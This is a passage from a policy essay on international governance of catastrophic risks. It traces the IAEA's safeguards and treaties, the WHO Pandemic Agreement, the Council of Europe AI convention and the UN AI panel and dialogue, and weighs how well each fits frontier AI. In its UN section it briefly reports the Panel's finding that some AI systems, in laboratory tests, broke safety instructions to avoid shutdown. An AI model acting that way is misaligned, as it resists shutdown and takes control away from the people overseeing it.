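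A deeper problem with the bargain is that the agency's job includes providing nuclear help, which makes weapons easier to build. American officials had noticed this before the conference and went ahead, partly because they expected other suppliers to be less careful. In a review of a recent history of the agency, the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) notes that states that received nuclear assistance have been more likely to pursue weapons. Some of them may have sought assistance because they already wanted a bomb, so this doesn't prove that the help caused it.

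### Reserved seats on the Board

Most of the agency's power belongs to its Board of Governors. The General Conference, where every member has a seat, can send the budget back to the Board but cannot change it. The statute originally gave the Board 23 seats, using a formula that India had devised:

| Seats | Who held them |
|---|---|
| 5 | The most advanced nuclear states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada |
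| 5 | The most advanced state in each region that had none of those five: Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia |
| 2 | Uranium producers taking turns: Belgium with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance, in practice one of four Nordic countries |
| 10 | Members that the General Conference elected for two years |

The formula guaranteed influence to the countries that had the technology or the uranium, without giving any of them a veto. In June 1958, for example, the Board voted 17 to 6 to reject an Indian proposal, supported by the Soviet Union, to put off creating a safeguards division. The Board has since grown to 35 seats, filled by much the same formula. If a country breaks the rules, the Board can withdraw the agency's help, but for anything stronger it has to report the country to the Security Council, where the five permanent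 members have the vetoes that Baruch wanted to remove.

The agency initially gave 19 NGOs consultative status, which let them attend some meetings and present their views. In 1959 Western governors rejected an application from a federation of scientists that they considered a communist mouthpiece, and the Soviet bloc blocked all further applications in response. After nearly two years of argument, the Board quietly dropped the procedure. The Board also decided to meet in private, which Fischer believes eventually helped it reach decisions faster. Wilson and Baum wanted NGOs and experts to be closely involved in their proposed body, which may be hard to combine with work on weapons.

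### How little the first safeguards covered

Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material never came about. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but almost none of it reached the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Countries found it simpler to buy directly from a supplier, and many members of the US Congress wanted to choose the buyers themselves. Because safeguards came with the agency's help, and few countries bought through it, the agency had few inspections to carry out.

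In 1958 the United States also agreed to rely on inspections by EURATOM, Western Europe's nuclear community, for its exports there. This kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe for almost two decades. It also gave the Soviet Union less reason to support the agency's safeguards, because they would not apply to West Germany, the country whose nuclear industry worried the Soviets most.

In 1959, the agency applied its first safeguards, which covered a single research reactor in Japan. The Board adopted general rules in 1961, but only for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, including their names and arrival time, and enter by a route the government chose. The government could also reject an inspector.

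This changed in 1963, when the Soviet Union began supporting safeguards. Fischer attributes the change mainly to concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. The Board extended the rules to larger reactors and then to plants that make or reprocess fuel. By June 1970 it had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors and 4 other plants. However, a country could still have one reactor under safeguards and another that was never inspected.

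### A treaty from another forum

The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed much of this gap. Governments negotiated it in disarmament talks in Geneva, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and prohibits every other party from acquiring nuclear explosives. Those parties must also conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts virtually all their nuclear material under safeguards, whether or not the agency has helped them.

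A month after the treaty entered into force, the agency's Board set up a committee to work out how to do this. The committee was open to all members, and 48 took part. It first met in June 1970 and produced a standard agreement by March 1971. Its members could build on a decade of experience with inspections, and the agency already employed inspectors. If the Geneva negotiators had also had to design and found an inspectorate, the treaty would probably have taken longer.

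At the 1956 conference, Thailand proposed a clause letting the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked for them. The clause went into the statute, though most of the drafters did not take it seriously. Some delegates thought it naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection, and a late-night committee did not bother to decide who would pay. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Founders of a technology body could include a similar clause, so that a future treaty could give the body new duties without another founding conference.

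The method at the centre of these inspections is material accountancy, which works much like checking a warehouse:

1. The operator divides a plant into areas and records all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one.
2. The government keeps national accounts and reports them to the agency.
3. At intervals, the operator measures everything in each area. Inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own.
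4. The agency compares the amount that should be there with the amount that is.

The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg, it should then contain 520 kg. If the operator finds only 519 kg, the missing kilogram could be a measurement error or a theft. Small percentage errors matter at large plants. In a 1967 trial at a reprocessing plant in New York State, ten inspectors got the unexplained difference below 0.3% of the material that passed through. At a plant handling ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium, a 0.3% error would be 30 kg. The agency's advisers estimated in 1977 that a beginner would need about 25 kg for a bomb.

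Accountancy also can't find material or plants that nobody has declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. But a high bank of earth hid another part of the site, where Iraq did important work on a nuclear weapon. The extent of Iraq's secret programme became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991. This supports the view of the American officials of 1946 that inspection alone was not enough.

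### Two treaties in the five months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, was in Moscow by early May to discuss the accident. On 21 May the Board decided to convene experts to draft two treaties. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 member states drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. A special session of the General Conference adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

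The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets up a system for warning other countries about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did on 27 October 1986. It now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency* (1986) entered into force the following February. It requires states to tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer.

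This is strong evidence for having a standing body before a catastrophe. The Board could order the drafting without first seeking a mandate from the General Assembly. Member states already had nuclear experts who knew the agency, and its staff had been working on emergency plans since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That accident had led to more studies and voluntary reporting, but not to these treaties. Before Chernobyl, the agency had struggled to set up a worldwide system for reporting accidents, apparently because the information was confidential or commercially sensitive. Chernobyl probably made governments willing to act, and the agency let them do so quickly.

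But these treaties were easy to accept. Each state still decides whether to help another after an accident, and neither treaty sets rules for building or running a reactor. Investigators later found that Soviet authorities had known about design faults in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl and had done little to correct them. Every government could still send experts to Vienna after Chernobyl, but some might be unable to after a global catastrophe.

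### How far the analogy with AI holds

Proposals for an international AI agency, including some current ones, often use the IAEA as a model. The analogy is weakest when it compares uranium with software. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, and inspectors can weigh it. Anyone who has the file of a trained AI model can copy it and leave the original in place, so an inspector checking the inventory after a theft could find nothing missing.

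Supporters of the analogy reply that computer chips are the equivalent of uranium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accepts that data and algorithms are easy to copy, but argues that developers can't train a frontier model without enormous computing power. Large data centres are easy to detect, and inspectors can measure their capacity. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Under one scheme the board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the data centre's owner would check that it had done so before providing the chips.

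This reply is fair as far as training is concerned. Nuclear knowledge is also easy to copy, and safeguards still work reasonably well because bomb material is hard to make. But the comparison fails once training ends. A government that steals a bomb design still has to produce the uranium, while one that steals a trained model already has the product of all that computing and needs only the chips to run it.

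The amount of computing that an AI agency would need to watch for also keeps falling. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall like this. An AI agency could keep lowering its threshold for inspection, but it would eventually have to inspect a huge number of ordinary businesses.

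Control of chips may spread beyond a few hands, as control of uranium did. After 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada tried to buy up nearly all the uranium outside the Soviet bloc. This worked for several years, but prospectors found more deposits, and in 1963 South Africa agreed to sell uranium to France without safeguards. A monopoly on a scarce input can give governments time to negotiate, but they shouldn't count on it to last.

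Inspectors can't learn what a model can do by counting chips, and the Scientific Advisory Board says that current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings. Governments also worry that inspectors would discover military or commercial secrets. Engineers might build chips that report certain facts about a training run and keep everything else private. Expert opinion on making this work between rival states ranges from thinking it would take about two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible. It would therefore be unwise for a treaty to depend on such chips, but the research is cheap enough to be well worth funding.

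Copying the IAEA's bargain would be risky. Ho and colleagues suggest offering countries access to advanced AI in return for joining a system of rules, but warn that this could spread dangerous capabilities, which is the same objection Molotov raised. It might be safer to let countries use a model through a controlled service than to give them the model itself, an option Eisenhower did not have with uranium.

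My biggest doubt about the analogy would remain even if all the technical problems were solved, because it concerns which countries the IAEA inspects.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have opened some civilian plants voluntarily, but Fischer concedes that for nearly forty years the agency was "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race". An AI agency could hardly exempt the few countries that build frontier models, but including them would raise the same dispute over who goes first that defeated the Baruch Plan.

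The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on safeguards from 1963 because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China might find a similar common interest in keeping the most dangerous AI models away from terrorists and criminals, long before either accepts limits on its own models.

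## Two treaties drafted by existing organisations, on pandemics and on AI

The IAEA could draft two treaties within months of Chernobyl because it already had staff, experts and a board that could order the work. If other existing organisations can do the same for newer dangers, governments may not need the new body that Wilson and Baum proposed. The WHO recently produced a treaty on pandemics, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced one on AI. By early December 2026, neither treaty had entered into force.

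### A pandemic treaty that no one can sign yet

The WHO could write a treaty without another body's permission because Article 19 of its constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt a convention on any matter within the WHO's competence by a two-thirds vote. It had used this power only once before, for tobacco. In December 2021, nearly two years into the Covid-19 pandemic, a special session of the assembly set up an intergovernmental body to negotiate a pandemic treaty and asked for a result by May 2024.

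The negotiators missed that deadline, and the assembly gave them another year. The hardest dispute was about what countries should get in return for sharing dangerous pathogens. During the pandemic, poorer countries had shared virus samples and genetic data, then waited for vaccines while richer countries bought most of the early supply. The poorer countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines in the next pandemic. Countries with large drug companies wanted quick access to samples without heavy obligations on those companies.

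Governments agreed on a treaty by postponing most of this question. The assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a day after a committee approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had stopped negotiating in January, when President Trump ordered it to leave the WHO.

The agreement outlines a system in which participating drug companies would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. It leaves the working rules to an annex, which the assembly must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The WHO calls it legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country.

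A new working group was supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but did not, so the assembly extended the talks to May 2027. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs proposed by July 2026, one from the African governments and one from the EU. Both include a network of laboratories that the WHO would coordinate, recognised databases of genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, on what terms to share them, and when a user would owe something in return.

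The contracts matter because a treaty binds states, while companies make the vaccines. Many developing countries want the annex to include complete standard contracts. Otherwise, the annex would set minimum terms and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer later, leaving more to the companies' bargaining power. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke when talks resumed in September raised the issue of contracts. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

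The September round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. After another round in November, governments again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they do, countries will be able to start signing nearly five and a half years after the assembly set up the negotiating body.

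The WHO supplied the legal authority, a secretariat and nearly universal membership, but its assembly normally meets only once a year, in May, so each missed deadline has delayed the treaty by a full year. The assembly could have called a special session in late 2026, but Buder reports that negotiators thought an agreement by then was unlikely.

### Laboratories and engineered pathogens

An escaped or engineered pathogen is a health matter, so the WHO's mandate was wide enough to deal with one, but governments made little use of that mandate. Under the agreement's article on prevention, countries are to cover laboratory safety and security in their national plans, to prevent accidental exposure, misuse and release. How much they do depends on their capacities. The agreement has no inspection system and no specific limit on research that makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. Governments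 also specified that the WHO gets no power to direct national laws or policies, so it could not order a laboratory to stop an experiment.

The annex may apply to engineered pathogens after they have escaped. The draft definition that Ramakrishnan quotes covers any pathogen with the potential to spread sustainably among humans and cause a pandemic emergency, and it does not distinguish between natural and engineered ones. Sharing samples of an engineered virus would help companies develop a vaccine, but it would not stop someone from making the virus. Open access to its genetic sequence could help someone else recreate it, which is a reason to consider security as well as fairness when setting the terms of access.

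The WHO has a faster legal tool than a treaty. On a short list of subjects, its assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not reject them in time, without ratification. The list includes quarantine and the safety of biological products in international trade, but it probably can't be interpreted to cover experiments inside a country's own laboratories. The assembly amended its main health regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025.

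### The Council of Europe writes an AI convention

Wilson and Baum did not consider the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, but the Council's work on AI followed their plan fairly closely, with a period of study and then drafting. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the process to May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, called for a study of whether a legal framework was feasible. That September, it set up a temporary committee to carry out the study.

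The study came out in December 2020 and included the option of a framework convention. It gave three reasons for that form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The ministers then created a second committee to negotiate. It began work in 2022 and agreed on a text in March 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

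The ministers controlled both the study and the negotiation, so nobody had to seek a negotiating mandate from another body. Experienced Council staff wrote the early drafts with the committee's chair, and the Council also supplied human rights standards that its members had already accepted.

The EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part in the Council of Europe's talks. According to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), 68 civil society and industry representatives were observers.

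The main complaint about the process was that in early 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a smaller group that excluded NGOs. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites reporting by Euractiv that the United States proposed this. CAIDP, a campaign group for AI policy that had followed the talks for years, blamed non-member states in general and complained of "a secretive procedure for negotiations". The observers kept their place in the full committee and, according to EEAS's *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, commented on all the substantive chapters at the first reading of the draft in mid-2023.

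The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality by arguing that delegates need to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The argument is reasonable, and confidentiality was also the Council's normal practice. In the 1960s its ministers rejected a proposal to publish the working papers behind its treaties. But the secrecy has lasted well beyond the talks. When Stoyanova asked for the AI papers in 2025, the secretariat replied that governments' positions were not public. Outsiders therefore can't establish exactly which governments weakened which clauses.

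### Companies, security and research

The first draft, in June 2022, applied to AI activities by both public and private bodies. The most important change was that, by July 2023, the negotiators had removed the direct coverage of companies and other private bodies.

Governments were still arguing about it at a meeting in January 2024, where a US-led push to limit the treaty to public bodies deadlocked the talks. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan threatened not to sign. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter in which American technology groups took the same side, urging the US Secretary of State to oppose binding requirements for companies. In ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve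 outs*, a coalition of NGOs demanded equal treatment for the public and private sectors.

Under the compromise in the Council of Europe's treaty text (2024), a party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" by either applying the convention's main principles to them or taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report allows those measures to be voluntary. Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures.

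A government could therefore comply while leaving most AI developers to regulate themselves. Stoyanova is more optimistic, arguing that states still have a positive duty to protect people from harm by companies. Courts may agree, but until they do, this duty gives regulators little to enforce.

Three further exceptions matter even more for catastrophic risk:

- A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law.
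- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the convention's principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether they could be enforced. The research exemption is a particular problem for frontier AI because someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before its release.

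Letting NGOs into the drafting group probably would not have changed much. They had no vote, and the governments that wanted weaker rules for companies could threaten to walk away. But NGOs could have told the public who was asking for what while there was still time to object.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The EU plans to apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so ratification probably changes little for developers in Europe.

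The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The convention would enter into force three to four months after the last of these. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

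The other negotiators weakened the treaty to keep in five governments that had threatened not to sign. All five signed, but none has ratified. Although some may ratify later, the episode shows the risk of giving up a treaty's central rule to win over reluctant governments before they have committed to anything.

### How much a new body would have changed

Wilson and Baum argued that existing organisations' mandates cover catastrophic technology risks poorly. The Council of Europe's AI convention partly supports this. The Council's statute excludes national defence from its remit, and the convention repeats that exclusion in nearly the same words. The explanatory report also limits the treaty to the Council's concerns with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and states that the treaty is not intended to regulate AI technologies as such. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield,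 Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the convention among several efforts that many researchers consider insufficient for advanced AI.

Other gaps had little to do with mandates. The 2022 draft covered companies directly, and governments later removed that coverage although the Council's mandate had not changed. The WHO could have written strict rules for laboratories, but its members were more interested in who would get vaccines. A new body would have had many of the same member governments, with the same interests and the same companies lobbying them.

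Membership is a better argument for a new body. China had no part in the AI negotiations, although it is one of the few countries whose companies build the most capable models. Like any state that did not help negotiate the convention, it can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if every existing party consents to inviting it. The Council's ministers must also approve any amendment, and all parties must accept it before it takes effect. One slow parliament could delay a change for years, which is a poor arrangement for AI. By contrast, CITES and the Stockholm Convention can update their lists by majority vote.

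Existing organisations can draft a treaty faster than a new body can. The WHO went from a negotiating mandate to an adopted text in under three and a half years, and the Council of Europe took about five years from its first call for a study. A new body would first have to agree on its own rules, which the chemicals science panel had not managed almost 18 months after its founding. But the WHO and the Council of Europe were quick partly because each left its hardest question open. The WHO deferred pathogen sharing to an annex, and the Council of Europe let each government decide how to deal with companies.

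For pathogens, it would make sense to build on what the WHO already has. Once the Pandemic Agreement is in force, its parties could add a protocol on high-risk research, with inspections if they can agree on them. They would not need to found a new organisation, and the health ministries involved already know the subject. The case for a new body is stronger for frontier AI, because the one organisation that has produced a binding AI treaty does not include China and cannot deal with defence. The UN does include China and has begun its own work on AI.

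## The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue where governments meet companies, NGOs and researchers. These come closer than any earlier body to what Wilson and Baum wanted for AI, one of the four technologies. But the Assembly gave neither a mandate to negotiate, so they don't provide a way to move from studying AI to drafting a treaty.

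### From an advisory report to a resolution

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020 and formed it in October 2023. Its members did not represent governments or employers. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, took part in none.

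The members recommended a scientific panel, citing the climate panel as one precedent. It would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on useful applications, and extra reports when new risks emerged. They also recommended a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. Among other things, governments could use it to voluntarily share AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond.

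UN agencies were wary of relying on new law. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), to which more than 40 UN entities contributed, contrasted the fast pace of AI with the slow process of making international law. It favoured building on what the UN already had.

In September 2024 governments accepted both of the advisory body's ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, but left the details for later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led. According to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, governments first met in January 2025, received a draft in March and held their fifth reading of it on 12 May.

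The Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, warned other governments not to mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its main priorities. Those priorities included helping poorer countries build their own AI expertise.

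### What each body may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, gives the two bodies these roles:

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts with three-year terms | UN member states and other interested groups |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share lessons |
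| Product | One report a year, plus short thematic briefs | A summary by two co-chairs |
| Timetable | Up to two updates a year to the Assembly | Up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York |
| Power to negotiate a treaty | None | None |

The Panel's report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like the climate panel's. Governments agreed to half as many dialogues as the advisory body had recommended and left incident sharing off the list of topics. Both the Panel and the dialogue must keep to non-military AI.

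The second Dialogue comes closest to a negotiation. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. The AI resolution does not mention a legal instrument, whereas ECOSOC had told the Forum on Forests to consider recommending a mandate for a legal framework.

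### Forty experts and their first report

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Guterres recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or employer. The list included two Americans and two Chinese.

The United States requested a recorded vote on the list, although it had let the founding resolution pass by consensus less than six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

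American opposition has done less damage to the AI panel than it could do to a body of states, because the panel's members are individuals. President Trump could order the United States out of the climate panel, whose members are governments, but the two American scientists on the AI panel kept their seats.

The co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the term began. The climate panel took 21 months to complete its first assessment. The AI panel was probably faster partly because governments do not approve its text line by line. They can give their views to the co-chairs in the Assembly, but the experts decide what to publish.

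The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. AI is also reducing the expertise needed to make and use an engineered pathogen, though the Panel found that the size of that risk is poorly understood.

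The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good rules, but may get it too late to act. This is a problem for any plan to study first and draft later, including Wilson and Baum's. The Panel cited a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next.

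Thematic briefs could fill some of the gap between reports. The Panel has suggested subjects including the environment, child safety, financial markets, and how well existing governance tools work. It didn't name loss of control or engineered pathogens, although it left the list open. Those two would be better subjects for a fast brief than most of the ones it named, because a year's delay on them could do more harm.

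The military exclusion is a more serious limit. The Panel did not cover autonomous weapons, and it considers military chemical and biological risks outside its mandate. It can therefore assess whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help an army make one.

### How independent the Panel is

Guterres called the Panel "fully independent" when he introduced the co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Some governments had been less sure. Ukraine abstained in the vote on members because of Russia's nominee, who its delegate said had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Britain supported the Panel but urged members to publish their procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. A week after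 the launch, a commentary in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argued that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence.

The rules provide some protection by requiring candidates, and then members, to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it includes no procedure for handling serious conflicts. It also invites companies to help fund the Panel, so a company could legally pay towards an assessment of its own products as long as the UN makes the contribution public.

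None of this shows that anyone has distorted the Panel's findings. Publishing the disclosures and adopting the procedures that Britain asked for would be easy ways to answer some of the doubts. Giving governments control over the text would probably make the Panel less independent, judging by how they have used that control at the climate panel.

### The Dialogue in Geneva

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that over 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers. They came from 163 national delegations and more than 1,000 companies, NGOs, universities and other organisations. Far fewer developing countries took part in the climate panel when it began.

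NGOs and companies could speak at the dialogue. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* allotted two hours of the opening plenary to governments and then an hour to other groups. In the thematic sessions, governments and outside groups could both speak if they had signed up in advance, according to a United Nations transcript. Outside groups could also apply to co-chair a session. This was more than the Forum on Forests offered them, but less was at stake because nobody was negotiating a text.

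The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI could help development, provided that countries weigh the risks and build up their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
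- Governments and developers must consider human rights throughout a system's life, and especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments, if any, would disagree with anything on this list. It also leaves out the Panel's most alarming findings, on control and engineered pathogens, which the experts had presented to the same meeting. This is not surprising after two days of talks among 163 delegations, most of them from countries that build no frontier models and have more immediate problems. But it suggests that the Dialogue's priorities may turn out quite different from those of a treaty on catastrophic risk.

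At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and other initiatives, which Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues list in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). He is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to carry them out.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They have a harder job than their predecessors, who could write a summary on their own authority, because they need governments to agree. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the main difficulty is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the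 minimum they will all accept.

### A divided vote in November

In late November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee handles economic and development questions and includes all UN members. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the details from a UN press release of 25 November. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and it also covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue.

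The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft would not duplicate existing processes. As Алешин reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026), Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations.

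The 57 included supporters of the Panel. The EU, Canada, Australia, Norway and Switzerland had all welcomed it in February. Not all of the 79 that voted in favour endorsed a larger role for the UN. Mexico, for example, asked governments to respect the two bodies' existing mandates. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

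The committee's texts are recommendations to the full Assembly, which usually votes on them in the second half of December, so the draft was almost certainly still waiting for that vote in early December. Even if the Assembly adopts it, the Panel and the Dialogue will not gain the power to negotiate. The committee vote may hurt the mood of the May consultations, because governments that agreed on founding the two bodies have now voted against each other on a text about supporting them.

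### A commission of leaders and executives

Just after the Geneva Dialogue, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, held its annual AI for Good summit in the same city. The UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission there. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the commission has more than 40 members. They include heads of state, senior UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and China's ZTE, but the American and Chinese governments are not members.

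The commission is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust in it, but it cannot make rules. Its model is a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010. About a quarter of the world's people are still offline after 15 years of that commission's advocacy.

The commission has no civil society or academic members. In an open letter to the head of the ITU, critics wrote that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who also sits on the scientific panel, signed the letter. She argued that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people. The campaign group Access Now planned a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

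The critics have a good case, because a body meant to build trust has little reason to exclude the people most likely to notice failures. NGOs and academics can still take part in the Dialogue, the only one of the three bodies formally linked to a decision by governments. But whatever NGOs say in the public sessions, executives who sit on a commission with presidents will find it easier to make their case in private.

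### How the Assembly could start a treaty process

The most likely opportunity is the review of the Global Digital Compact. Oweke (2026), who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, expects it between October 2027 and August 2028. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, he writes that governments could have the Dialogue produce a negotiated outcome instead of a co-chairs' summary, launch talks on an international legal instrument, or close both bodies down.

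A negotiated outcome would be the easiest of these to confuse with a treaty process. Governments could spend years negotiating a non-binding declaration, as they did on forests. If they want a treaty, they need a mandate to negotiate a legally binding text.

The Assembly could set up a negotiating committee before the review, by a separate resolution at any session, as it did for the climate convention. The Panel's members could then continue their assessments without having to negotiate for anyone. The Assembly could also give the committee a wider mandate than the Panel's, although governments that insisted on excluding military AI in 2025 would probably do so again. Governments could also discuss military uses in the Security Council, which met on AI in September 2026.

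Past treaties suggest a rough timeline. If negotiations opened in October 2027 and went as quickly as the climate talks, governments would adopt a text around March 2029, and it would enter into force in early 2031, or in late 2035 at the pace of the High Seas Treaty.

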